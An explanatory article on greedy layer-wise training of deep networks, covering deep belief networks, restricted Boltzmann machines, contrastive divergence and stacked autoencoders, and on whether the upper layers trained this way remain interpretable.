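# Training deep networks one layer at a time, and whether the upper layers stay interpretable

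## How a deep network is trained one layer at a time

Greedy layer-wise training builds a deep neural network from the bottom up. An engineer trains one layer, freezes its weights, runs the data through it, and trains the next layer on the output. The usual alternative is end-to-end training, in which all the layers learn together from one objective. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained networks layer by layer as early as 1965, and the method returned to prominence in 2006 as a way to prepare deep networks that researchers could not yet train well end to end. End-to-end training has since become standard. Work on the greedy method continues, partly because it needs less memory and partly because a single layer is easier to analyse than a whole network.

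The method is also relevant to interpretability, the degree to which a person can tell what the parts of a network respond to. A first layer trained on images often learns to detect features a person can name, such as an edge at a certain angle. If every later layer learns in the same simple way from the layer below, one might expect the later layers to be just as readable. Most studies have measured only how accurately the network classifies, which doesn't show whether its later layers are readable.

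### Layers, weights and objectives

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For an image, the first list holds the brightness values of the pixels. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes a single number. It multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The commonest such function replaces negative totals with zero, so that the unit's output, or activation, is

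h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Training changes the weights w and the constant b. Hidden layers are the layers between the input and the final output, and a network with several of them is deep. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every number in the layer below. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, each unit takes input from only a small patch, often 3 by 3 positions, and the layer applies the same weights at every position. A channel is the map of responses that one set of weights produces across the image.

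In *Forward Thinking*, Hettinger, Christensen and colleagues (2017) trained a fully connected network to recognise handwritten digits. The network has hidden layers of 150, 100 and 50 units and an output layer of 10 units, one for each digit. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 input numbers, so the first layer has 784 × 150 = 117,600 weights and the second has 150 × 100 = 15,000.

Training a network requires an objective, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For classification this is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Gradient descent lowers the objective in small steps. Each step involves calculating whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the objective, then moving the weight in the direction that lowers it. This calculation is easy for the last layer, but a weight in the first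 layer affects the objective only through the layers above it. Backpropagation traces this effect by starting from the error at the output and working backwards one layer at a time, using the chain rule.

End-to-end training uses backpropagation through the whole network, so the hidden layers have no training objective of their own. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) points out that the only signal that drives the weights comes from the output. In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018) count this as a drawback because it specifies each middle layer's role only indirectly and leaves it unclear how the layers work together. A practical drawback is that the computer must keep every layer's activations in memory until the backward pass reaches them.

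Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. It is easy enough that Nøkland and Eidnes (2019) warn against drawing strong conclusions from good results on it in *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals*. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. ImageNet, in its usual form, contains about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. It is much harder than CIFAR-10. Belilovsky and colleagues found that a convolutional network with one hidden layer scored 61% on CIFAR-10 and only 12.3% on ImageNet.

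### The greedy procedure

A stage is the layer, or small group of layers, that one step of the procedure trains. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Build stage 1 with random weights. Attach whatever temporary parts its objective requires, such as a small classifier that guesses the label from the stage's output.
2. Train stage 1 and the temporary parts together on the original data.
3. Freeze stage 1, which means fixing its weights so that later training cannot alter them. Discard the temporary parts.
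4. Pass every training example through stage 1. The outputs form a new data set, in which a list of activations stands in for each image.
5. Train stage 2 on the new data set with fresh temporary parts, then freeze it and pass the data through it in turn.
6. Repeat until there are enough stages, or until another one brings no improvement.
7. Fit a final classifier on the top stage. Either stop there, or unfreeze everything and fine-tune, which means training all the layers together for a while from the weights that the greedy steps produced.

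In the digit network of Hettinger and colleagues, stage 1 turned each image of 784 numbers into a list of 150, and the 100 units of stage 2 received only that list, not the pixels. Each time they added a layer, the network's accuracy dipped because the new weights were random, and then recovered. They did no fine-tuning. They advise against training the first stage for long, arguing that adding a layer brings a bigger gain than training the existing one further. In a second, convolutional network, they trained each of the first two stages for a single pass over the data.

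"Greedy" means making the best available choice at each step without looking ahead. If W₁ to W_J are the weights of J stages, end-to-end training minimises one objective L(W₁, …, W_J) over all of them at once. Greedy training minimises L₁(W₁), then L₂(W₂) with W₁ fixed, then L₃(W₃) with W₁ and W₂ fixed. Each of these is a local objective, meaning that its gradient does not pass to any other stage. Backpropagation is still used within a stage, because the stage and its temporary classifier may together be two or three layers deep, but it does not continue into earlier stages.

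Adding a stage need not increase the error on the training data. Suppose stage 3 has finished training and its temporary classifier makes some average error on that data. Stage 4 could copy its input (the function max(0, x) leaves non-negative numbers unchanged) and reuse the classifier from stage 3, giving the same error. The best available weights for stage 4 must therefore do at least as well. Belilovsky and colleagues prove this for stages that do not shrink the image, provided the engineer keeps the best weights found during training. The guarantee covers only the objective on the training data, not performance on new images or whether a person could interpret any unit.

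A stage can be trained with or without labels. Supervised training usually works as in step 1, where a temporary classifier predicts which object is in the image and the stage learns to produce output that makes this prediction easier. An unsupervised stage learns from the images alone, for example by learning to reconstruct its input from a compressed version, as several methods from 2006 and 2007 did. When unsupervised stages are followed by fine-tuning with labels, the greedy part is called unsupervised pretraining.

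A more recent unsupervised objective, Barlow Twins, uses two altered copies of each image, made for instance by cropping it in two ways. It rewards a layer for producing matching outputs for the two copies and penalises it when different output numbers duplicate one another. In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, Mansur and Zylberberg (2026) used this objective to train a four-layer convolutional network one layer at a time. Each layer had 250 passes through CIFAR-10 while the layers below it stayed frozen. That made 1,000 passes in total, the same number as their end-to-end version of the network had.

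Layers with local objectives can be trained one at a time or all at once. Nøkland and Eidnes gave every hidden layer its own supervised objective and trained all the layers at the same time, cutting the backward signal after each one. They note that their method could also train the layers one at a time, which would save more memory. *Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs* (Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon, 2019) uses the same kind of stage and trains all the stages simultaneously. Each batch of images travels up the network, and every stage updates as the batch passes through it. This allows faster training because different machines can work on different stages in parallel, but every stage above the first has to learn from data that keep changing.

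### Two kinds of bad early layer

An upper stage can only be as good as its input allows, and that input can keep changing while the stages below are learning. As stage 1 learns, the activations it produces for the same photograph change, so stage 2 must adjust to them while learning its own task. This is the moving-target problem. Layers also change during end-to-end training, but all the changes serve a single objective. With separate local objectives, a change that helps stage 1 may make things worse for stage 2. *The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) attributes part of the weakness of Forward-Forward training, a simultaneous method, to this. The problem is not always serious. Belilovsky and colleagues prove that upper stages still converge if the stages below settle quickly enough, and in some of their experiments simultaneous training generalised better than sequential training.

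In sequential training, stage 2 starts only when stage 1 has stopped for good, so the inputs to stage 2 don't change while it trains. But this can also make mistakes permanent. Stage 1 may have trained too briefly, on noisy data, or on an objective that rewarded the wrong thing. If it gives identical outputs for a certain 4 and a certain 9, every later stage receives the same numbers for both digits and must return the same answer, however long it trains. Mansur and Zylberberg describe the underlying problem: an early layer learns without information about the layers that will use its output, including which details they will need.

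Fine-tuning can correct errors in the early layers, because it unfreezes them and trains them on the final objective. A purely greedy network never revises its early layers, and theoretical results show that this makes it fail on some tasks. But many errors in a frozen layer are harmless. If the layer has distorted the data without merging cases that need to stay separate, the next stage can learn to work around the distortion, because it trains on the frozen layer's actual output.

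Simulations of imperfect hardware give some support to this more hopeful view. Certain experimental chips store weights as electrical conductances and cannot set them precisely, so every layer contains errors. In *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026) simulated training on such chips by replaying measurements from real devices, using photographs of house numbers as the task. On the more erratic type of device, their greedy method reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 31.5% for backpropagation. On a steadier type, the two were nearly equal, at 82.5% and 82.2%. Much of the greedy method's advantage arises because backpropagation's learning signal has to pass down through all the faulty weights above each layer. These accuracy figures don't show what the units in the noisy layers had learned to respond to.

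### Three tests of interpretability

A unit is interpretable if a person can correctly describe its response. Researchers commonly use three tests to check whether a description is correct, and these tests sometimes give different results.

In the recognition test, a person looks at the images, or parts of images, that activate a unit most strongly and describes what they have in common, such as a curve open to the left or a dog's snout. The description passes if it also predicts how the unit responds to images the person has not yet seen. Without that check the test is weak, because people are good at finding a common theme in any small set of pictures.

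The selectivity test uses labels instead of a judge. Someone labels a set of images by category, and a unit passes if it responds strongly to one category and weakly to the rest. This takes less work and is easier to repeat, but it can only find categories that somebody thought to label, so a unit that responds to a clear pattern outside those categories will fail.

The concentration test measures whether a whole layer's information about a known property, such as which digit an image shows, is in a few dimensions of the layer's output or spread across hundreds. A dimension may be a single unit or a fixed weighted combination of units. If two or three dimensions carry nearly all the information about the property, a person can find and watch them.

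The main tool for the concentration test is the probe, a simple classifier that a researcher fits to a frozen layer's output to learn what is easy to extract from it. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class. Mansur and Zylberberg used an even simpler probe, which finds the training images whose activations most resemble those of the new image and takes a vote among their labels. To test concentration, one compares a probe fitted to the whole layer with a probe fitted to only a few of its dimensions. If the second is nearly as accurate, those few dimensions are enough. A high score on the whole layer, which is the number that papers usually report, shows only that the information is easy to extract from somewhere in the layer. A layer can score highly without containing a single unit that a person could describe. Probes also miss information in a form too complex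 for a simple classifier to use. Mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, includes that information.

Measures of how a layer arranges its information can seem more closely related to interpretability than they are. Mansur and Zylberberg compute a score for how evenly the differences between classes spread over independent directions in a layer's output. A high score helps a classifier. It doesn't show that information about each class is poorly concentrated, because the spread would also be even if every class had its own direction. The score also stays the same if the whole representation is rotated, which mixes every unit with every other. It therefore cannot distinguish a layer whose units each respond to a single class from one whose units each respond a little to everything.

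A trained layer can also pass one test and fail another. In one greedy method that Dupuis and colleagues study, the designer assigns each group of channels to a class in advance, and training rewards the group for the correct class when it responds strongly. The objective therefore encourages selectivity, at least for groups. But a channel can earn the reward by responding almost uniformly across the image, and the researchers found that the activation maps became more uniform with depth. Such a channel might pass the selectivity test while showing a person no recognisable shape. When the researchers changed the objective to reward contrast between neighbouring positions, edges and textures remained visible in the deep layers. Both versions used the same greedy schedule, so the difference came from the local objective. However, the researchers compared only how the activation maps looked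 and did not ask people to describe the units.

### Why readability need not pass upward

Some properties of single layers carry over to a whole stack. For example, if no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can a stack of them. Belilovsky and colleagues describe networks with one hidden layer as easier to interpret, analyse and optimise than deep ones. They propose building deep networks by solving a series of such shallow problems, hoping that the result will inherit many properties of its parts. Their propositions support this for training error and for how small errors accumulate. Interpretability is harder to inherit, because a unit has to be described in terms of something, and a greedy stage is shallow only relative to the stage directly below it.

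If each unit takes input from 5 units in the layer below, a third-layer unit depends on up to 5 × 5 = 25 first-layer units. If each takes input from 20, it depends on up to 400. The actual numbers may be lower, since second-layer units may share some of their inputs and many weights may be close to zero. In the fully connected digit network, all second-layer units share the same inputs, so a third-layer unit depends on all 150 first-layer units. Each of those reaches it by 100 different routes, for 15,000 routes in all.

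The number of units understates the difficulty, because a person wants to know which combinations of units matter. Suppose every unit is either on or off, and switches on if at least three of its five inputs are on. A second-layer unit then switches on for 16 of the 32 possible patterns in its inputs, few enough for a person to look through. A third-layer unit that takes input from five such units, none of which share inputs, switches on for 16⁶ patterns of first-layer activity. That is about 16.8 million, or half of all the patterns that 25 units can form. The third-layer unit is still simple in terms of the second layer, but there may be no short description of what those 16.8 million patterns have in common in terms of the first layer, and one in terms of the image is even less likely.

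A person may be able to describe a third-layer unit without looking at any first-layer patterns, however many there are. If its five second-layer inputs respond to a left eye, a right eye, a nose, a mouth and a chin, the unit responds to faces. Upper layers can therefore stay interpretable if each layer below them consists of units that people can name accurately. Accuracy matters more as layers are added. If a person's description of each second-layer unit is right for nine images in ten, and the mistakes are independent, all five descriptions are right together for only 59% of images. A third-layer unit that takes a majority vote of its inputs will tolerate some of these mistakes, but one that needs all five at once will not.

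This arithmetic does not depend on the training method, so a network trained end to end has the same fan-in and the same 16.8 million patterns. Greedy training lets researchers choose each stage's objective separately and inspect the stage before training later ones on top of it. Whether this makes the upper layers easier to interpret depends on the objective. If a stage is trained only to help its temporary classifier, the objective does not reward units that a person could name.

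## Deep belief networks, 2006

In the greedy method that attracted attention in 2006, each stage learned to model its own input, that is, to give high probability to data resembling the training data. This required no temporary classifiers. The finished stack could generate new images, which its inventors used to see what the network had learned.

### What made deep networks hard to train

Backpropagation worked for networks with one or two hidden layers. Geoffrey Hinton writes in *Learning multiple layers of representation* that it performed poorly in deeper networks and needed labelled data.

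Belief networks could learn without labels. A belief network generates an image from the top down. The units in the top layer switch on or off at random, their states set the probabilities for the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. Training the network means working backwards from an image to the hidden units that probably produced it, which is difficult because of an effect called explaining away. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, illustrate it with a house that suddenly jumps. The cause could be an earthquake or a truck hitting the house, which are independent events with odds of about 22,000 to 1 against each. After the jump, one of them has almost certainly happened, but learning that there was an earthquake makes the truck very unlikely again. Hidden units that could each account for the same pixels become dependent in the same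 way once the image is known. With hundreds of such units, there is no quick way to work out which combinations are probable. The approximations then in use could be poor in the deepest layer, and they required learning all the weights together, which took much longer as networks grew.

Earlier methods, including the layered networks of the 1960s, had also built a complicated model from simple ones in sequence. In boosting, each new model trains on data reweighted to emphasise the examples earlier models got wrong. One form of principal components analysis finds a direction in which the data vary, removes that variation, and then finds the next direction. Hinton and colleagues instead gave each new model the output of the previous one, which was a transformed version of the data.

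### The restricted Boltzmann machine

Each stage of their network is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a model that Paul Smolensky introduced in 1986. It has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units. Every unit is either on (1) or off (0). Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and the same weight applies in both directions. "Restricted" means that units within a layer are not connected to each other.

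The machine assigns an energy to each combination of visible states v and hidden states h. Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, writes it as

E(v, h) = −Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j, and aᵢ and bⱼ are constants called biases. Low energy means high probability: p(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h))/Z. The number Z is the sum of e^(−E) over every possible combination of states, which makes it impractical to compute exactly for a large machine.

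The conditional probabilities are much easier. Given the visible units, the hidden units are independent of one another, so explaining away does not arise. Each one switches on with probability

p(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The same holds in the other direction: p(vᵢ = 1 | h) = σ(aᵢ + Σⱼ hⱼwᵢⱼ).

A hidden unit might connect to a square of four pixels, with weights of 2.5 for the two on the left and −2.5 for the two on the right, and a bias of −2. If both left pixels have ink and neither right pixel does, the unit's total input is −2 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 3, and it switches on with probability σ(3) ≈ 0.953. If all four pixels have ink, the weights cancel, so the total is −2, the same as for an empty square, and the probability is only 0.119. The unit is a crude detector for a vertical edge with ink on its left, and a person can tell this from the four weights alone.

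Training should raise the probability of the training images. The exact rule for changing a weight is

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩model),

where ε is a small step size. The first average is how often pixel i and hidden unit j are on together when the visible units hold training images. The second is how often they are on together when the machine runs freely, and a good estimate of it requires updating the two layers in alternation for a very long time.

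Contrastive divergence is a shortcut that replaces the free-running average with one from a brief reconstruction. It sets the visible units to a training image, samples the hidden units, uses them to reconstruct the image, and computes the hidden units once more from the reconstruction. The update becomes

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction).

Suppose the four-pixel machine has one hidden unit and no biases on its pixels. Given the edge image, the hidden unit has a probability of 0.953 of switching on, and suppose it does. The reconstruction then gives each left pixel a probability of σ(2.5) ≈ 0.924 and each right pixel 0.076, and from these values the hidden unit's new probability is 0.904. For a left pixel, the two averages are 1 × 0.953 = 0.953 and 0.924 × 0.904 ≈ 0.835, so with ε = 0.1 the weight rises from 2.5 to about 2.512. For a right pixel, the averages are 0 and 0.069, so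 the weight falls from −2.5 to about −2.507, and together the two changes make the unit a slightly stronger edge detector.

The shortcut is crude, and Tieleman (2007), in *Some investigations into energy-based models*, found that it does not follow the gradient of any function. Salakhutdinov and Murray (2008), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks*, measured its effect by training machines with 500 hidden units on MNIST and estimating the average log probability they gave to test images. The average was −125.53 with one reconstruction step, −105.50 with three, and −86.34 when the number of steps rose gradually to 25. The last machine therefore gave a typical test image about 10¹⁷ times the probability that the first did. Hinton argues that one step is still good enough for a stage in a stack, because the hidden units keep most of the information in the image, which the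 next stage needs.

### Stacking the machines

Hinton and colleagues stacked these machines using the greedy procedure. They trained each new machine on the activation probabilities of the hidden units below it, as if those probabilities were pixels.

The resulting network is a deep belief network. Only its top two layers keep their two-way connections, so it is not simply a large Boltzmann machine. When the network generates an image, the connections below those layers run only downwards. Hinton (2005) credits Yee-Whye Teh with first proposing this hybrid. To go from an image to the top layer, the network applies the frozen weights upwards in a single pass.

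Hinton and colleagues show that a restricted Boltzmann machine is equivalent to a belief network with infinitely many layers that all share the same weights. The upper layers of this infinite network supply exactly the prior probabilities that cancel explaining away. Training the bottom machine first therefore amounts to training a very deep network on the assumption that all its layers have the same weights. Once the bottom machine is frozen and the next one is being trained, the layers above no longer have to share the bottom machine's weights.

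### Why another layer can improve the model

A trained machine's weights determine two things: the probability p(h) of each hidden pattern, and the probability p(v|h) of each image given a hidden pattern. Together they give the probability of an image:

p(v) = Σₕ p(h) p(v|h).

*Deep belief networks* (Hinton, 2009) explains that stacking keeps p(v|h) and replaces p(h) with a better model of the hidden patterns that the training images produce.

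These patterns have structure for the new machine to learn. Suppose two hidden units each turn on with probability 0.9 for one half of the images and 0.1 for the other half. Each unit is then on half the time. If they were independent across the data set, both would be on for 25% of images, but they are on together for (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41%. The bottom machine's own p(h) may already capture some of this structure, and if it captured all of it, a second machine would have nothing to add.

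The proof that a better p(h) gives a better model of the images uses a lower bound on log p(v). Let Q(h|v) be the probability that the frozen bottom machine gives to hidden pattern h for image v. Then

log p(v) ≥ Σₕ Q(h|v)[log p(h) + log p(v|h)] − Σₕ Q(h|v) log Q(h|v).

The two sides are equal only if Q(h|v) is the correct distribution over hidden patterns under the whole model. The argument runs as follows.

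1. Start the new machine with the bottom machine's weights, turned upside down. The two-stage model is then identical to the bottom machine alone, Q is correct, and the two sides are equal.
2. Freeze the bottom machine. This fixes Q(h|v) and p(v|h), so only log p(h) can still change.
3. Train the new machine on hidden patterns drawn from Q. This raises the average of log p(h) over those patterns, which raises the right-hand side.
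4. Q is no longer exactly correct, so a gap may open between the two sides. But log p(v) cannot be lower than the right-hand side, which is now higher than where both sides started.

If both sides averaged −90 over the training images at the start and the right-hand side has risen to −88, the average of log p(v) must be at least −88. The guarantee is weaker for a third machine because the two sides are no longer equal when it starts training. The bound can then rise while log p(v) falls.

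Practice departs from the proof in several ways. A second machine can start from the bottom machine's weights only if it has as many hidden units as the bottom machine has pixels. In the network that Hinton and colleagues trained on MNIST, the bottom machine has 784 pixels and the second machine has 500 hidden units. Salakhutdinov and Murray note that researchers don't usually start from the lower machine's weights. The proof also assumes exact maximum-likelihood training, and Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold under contrastive divergence. They also trained the upper machines on activation probabilities instead of the sampled on-off patterns that the proof assumes. In slides for a later course, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues concede that the proof applies only to "unreal cases". The proof makes stacking reasonable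 to try, but researchers have to measure whether a given layer helps.

On MNIST, adding a second layer produced only a small measured gain in likelihood. Using the bound alone, Salakhutdinov and Murray could not find a significant improvement over a single machine. Murray and Salakhutdinov then developed a more accurate estimate, in *Evaluating probabilities under high-dimensional latent variable models*, for a network with hidden layers of 500 and 2,000 units. The network's average log probability on the test images was −84.55, against −86.34 for the best single machine with 500 hidden units. The number of contrastive divergence steps had made a far larger difference than the second layer.

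A later paper, *Layer-wise training of deep generative models*, changes the training objective for a lower stage to an optimistic estimate of how well the whole model could perform once the upper layers are in place. It reports better performance than stacked restricted Boltzmann machines.

The bound applies only to the likelihood of the data. Like the guarantee on training error for supervised stages, it implies nothing about interpretability. Two networks that give every image the same probability have the same likelihood, even if one has a hidden unit for each recognisable stroke and the other represents every stroke across hundreds of units.

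### The result on handwritten digits

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a network of 784 input pixels and hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. The 2,000 top units were connected to both the second hidden layer and ten label units, one for each digit. The network had 784 × 500 + 500 × 500 + 510 × 2,000 ≈ 1.66 million weights. They trained the first two stages without labels, while the top stage learned which labels go with which patterns of the 500 units below it.

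Each stage trained for 30 passes through 44,000 images, which took a few hours. To classify a test image, the researchers passed it up to the second hidden layer, tried each of the ten labels with that layer's 500 values, and chose the label that had the highest probability under the top machine. After greedy training alone, the network misclassified 2.49% of the test images.

They then fine-tuned the whole network, because once the upper layers had trained, the lower weights and the upward pass were no longer the best available. Their fine-tuning method, the up-down algorithm, doesn't use backpropagation. It gives each lower connection separate upward and downward weights. On the way up, the network samples hidden states for a real image and adjusts the downward weights so that each layer better reconstructs the one below. The top machine then runs for a few steps and updates its weights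 by contrastive divergence. On the way down, the network generates states for the lower layers and adjusts the upward weights to better recover the states that produced them.

Fine-tuning for 300 passes reduced the number of mistakes from 249 to 139, an error of 1.39%. The researchers then continued training on all 60,000 training images and reached 1.25%. The whole process took about a week. They compared the network with other methods on a version of the task where no method uses the layout of the pixels, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would make no difference.

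| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Deep belief network after fine-tuning | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Backpropagation, hidden layers of 500 and 300 units | 1.51% |
| Backpropagation, one hidden layer of 800 units | 1.53% |
| Nearest neighbour, best version | 2.8% |
| Backpropagation, hidden layers of 500 and 150 units, older objective | 2.95% |

The deep belief network beat the support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, by 15 images out of 10,000. When the researchers trained the finished network for another six weeks, its error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%, a range of 19 images. The result therefore shows that a deep network trained this way could match or slightly beat the best general methods. Methods that used the layout of the pixels did better. A convolutional network had an error of 0.95%, and another reached 0.4% using artificially distorted training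 images.

After greedy training alone, the deep belief network did worse than the better backpropagation networks. It outperformed them only after fine-tuning revised its lower layers. The comparison doesn't show how much greedy training contributed, because the backpropagation networks had at most two hidden layers. Later experiments compared deep networks with and without unsupervised pretraining to find out whether it helped and why.

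### Generating images from the top layer

A deep belief network can generate images, so Hinton and colleagues could look at what it had learned in a way that was not possible with an ordinary classifier. They held one label unit on, such as the one for 4, and alternately updated the 2,000 units in the top layer and the 500 units below them. They then made a single pass down to the pixels to produce an image. They generated ten images for each digit, with 1,000 rounds of updates between images.

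They also started the top layers from an image of random dots and held a label fixed while the network ran. Every 20 rounds, they passed the state down to the pixels to see how it had changed. They describe this as looking into the network's mind, and say they mean "mind" literally. In their view, a mental state is a hypothetical world in which the internal representation would be an accurate perception, and the generated image shows that world.

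The method makes a complete state of the upper layers visible. If the network reliably generates varied, well-formed 4s when given the label 4, it has learned much more about the digit than a classifier needs to tell it from a 9. This is useful evidence about the whole model. Hinton and colleagues list among the advantages of their approach that the deep layers' representations are easy to interpret.

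These images are weak evidence about what any single unit represents, though. Each image depends on the joint state of 2,000 top units and then on two more layers of weights. A network could generate a convincing 4 whether one of its units stands for the crossbar or none stands for anything a person could name. Hinton and colleagues neither published a picture of what any one hidden unit responds to nor applied a recognition or selectivity test to the hidden units. The only units in the upper layers with a known meaning were the ten label units, whose meanings the researchers had assigned.

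The first hidden layer is easier to inspect than the second. Hinton recommends drawing each hidden unit's weights as an image, with each weight at the position of its pixel, to see which feature the unit has learned. A unit in the second hidden layer is connected to 500 first-layer units, which have no positions in the image, so drawing its weights the same way would produce a meaningless grid. Finding out what it responds to requires another method, such as activation maximisation, which searches for the input that makes the unit respond most strongly.

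## Stacked autoencoders and the test of unsupervised pretraining

An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input. It can replace a restricted Boltzmann machine in a stack, and ordinary backpropagation can train it. In 2006, a group at the Université de Montréal built deep networks from autoencoders, and over the next four years it ran the most thorough tests of whether unsupervised pretraining helps and why. Nearly all of these experiments measured accuracy, and one also compared the features in each layer before and after fine-tuning.

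### Autoencoders and denoising autoencoders

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns the input x into a list of activations h, called the code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code:

h = σ(b + Wx), x̂ = σ(c + Wᵀh).

Here σ is the function that gave the Boltzmann machine its probabilities, b and c are lists of constants, and Wᵀ means that the decoder uses the encoder's weights in the opposite direction. For inputs between 0 and 1, the usual loss is the cross-entropy between the input and its reconstruction:

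L(x, x̂) = −Σᵢ [xᵢ log x̂ᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log(1 − x̂ᵢ)].

A pixel with a value of 1 adds 0.105 to the loss if its reconstruction is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Older autoencoders minimised the squared error Σᵢ(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² instead.

To stack autoencoders, engineers train each one, then discard its decoder and keep its encoder. The second autoencoder learns to reconstruct the codes produced by the first encoder rather than the images.

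Boltzmann machines and autoencoders tend to keep different information about their inputs. Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a Boltzmann machine can ignore inputs that are independent of one another, because its biases already account for them. An autoencoder's loss rises with every input it fails to rebuild. When they trained each stage with both models' updates at once, the fine-tuned network misclassified 1.09% of MNIST test images, compared with 1.20% for Boltzmann machines alone and 1.41% for autoencoders alone.

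If the code is at least as long as the input, an autoencoder may reach a low loss by copying. With separate weights for the decoder, for example, the encoder could use tiny weights, for which σ is almost a straight line, and the decoder could use large ones to undo the effect. Sharing the weights blocks this route. A more general remedy is the denoising autoencoder, which Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues introduced in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (2008). It receives a damaged copy of the input and has to rebuild the undamaged original. If C(x) is the damaged copy, the loss becomes

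L(x, x̂), where x̂ = σ(c + Wᵀh(C(x))).

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, damaged each input by setting randomly chosen values to zero, trying proportions of up to 40%. If a square of four pixels has ink in the two on the left and the damage erases one of them, an autoencoder that copies its input will give that pixel a value near 0 and incur a large loss. To do better, it must learn that the two left pixels usually have ink together. Later stages work the same way, but with damaged codes from the stage below as their input.

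### The 2006 comparison

*Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, 2006) tested which part of Hinton's procedure mattered by comparing five kinds of network on MNIST. Four had three hidden layers and differed only in their pretraining: Boltzmann machines, autoencoders, greedy supervised stages, or none. The fifth had one hidden layer and no pretraining. The researchers then trained all five end to end on the labels. They used a separate validation set to choose the layer sizes.

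A second experiment limited the top hidden layer to 20 units. Differences of more than 0.1 percentage points on this test set are statistically significant.

| Preparation of the weights | Test error | Training error, 20 top units | Test error, 20 top units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machines | 1.2% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Autoencoders | 1.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Greedy supervised stages | 2.0% | 0% | 1.9% |
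| No pretraining | 2.4% | 0.59% | 2.2% |
| No pretraining, one hidden layer | 1.9% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

Without pretraining, the deep network did worse than the shallow one. Unsupervised pretraining with Boltzmann machines halved its error, and autoencoders did nearly as well. Greedy supervised pretraining also helped, but much less.

The group also tried two tasks with non-image inputs. In one, the network predicted the next month's return on a cotton futures contract from 13 averages of past returns and squared returns. A standard Boltzmann machine treats each input as the probability that a unit is on, which makes little sense for a financial return. Networks pretrained on that assumption had a test error of 45.0%, compared with 43.0% for a network with no pretraining. The error fell to 35.8% when the researchers changed the first machine so that its inputs could take any value, with a bell-shaped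 distribution. So fine-tuning failed to repair the harm done by a badly chosen objective in the first stage. On the other task, predicting a property of abalone from a standard data set, pretraining made almost no difference even with this change.

Pretraining without labels can help only if the structure of the inputs is related to the target. In the cotton task this relationship was weak, so the researchers added a supervised update to the unsupervised one in the first stage only. This reduced the error further, to 31.4%. They report that once the first layer contained information about the target, it tended to stay in the layers above.

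### Why the supervised stages did worse

Bengio and colleagues suggest that supervised stages are too greedy. A stage trained with a temporary classifier keeps what that classifier can use immediately and may discard information that only a deeper network could use.

Suppose a label depends on whether an odd number of 16 independent features are present, each with a 50% chance of being present. Knowing any 15 of them doesn't help predict the label, so keeping some of the features doesn't improve a supervised stage's predictions unless that stage can compute the label on its own. Training an autoencoder would favor keeping all 16, because it needs them to reconstruct the input, and later layers could then combine them a few at a time.

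Larochelle and colleagues added a control that supports this explanation. They trained an unsupervised model with no hidden layer to predict each pixel from all the others, and used its weights to prepare each layer of a deep network. Although this objective does not depend on how the network will later use the weights, the fine-tuned network had an error of 1.85%, compared with 2.04% for supervised stages. However, neither paper measured what the supervised stages had discarded, for example by fitting probes to them. Small fully connected networks on MNIST are also a narrow basis for judging supervised stages, and later experiments with convolutional stages gave better results.

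Larochelle and colleagues also tested how many layers were useful. They trained on 10,000 images of randomly rotated digits, which are much harder to classify than ordinary MNIST digits.

| Hidden layers | No pretraining | Autoencoders | Boltzmann machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.22% | 11.43% | 10.47% |
| 2 | 10.63% | 9.88% | 9.54% |
| 3 | 11.98% | 9.22% | 8.80% |
| 4 | 11.73% | 9.20% | 8.83% |

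Adding a third layer made the network worse without pretraining but improved it with pretraining. Adding a fourth layer to the pretrained network made no clear difference. The larger number of weights alone does not explain the gain, because three layers of 1,000 units, with about 2.8 million weights, had an error of 9.38%, while a single layer of 4,000 units, with about 3.2 million weights, had an error of 10.47%. However, stacking does not automatically improve a representation, since a stack of purely linear stages, for instance, can do no more than one linear stage.

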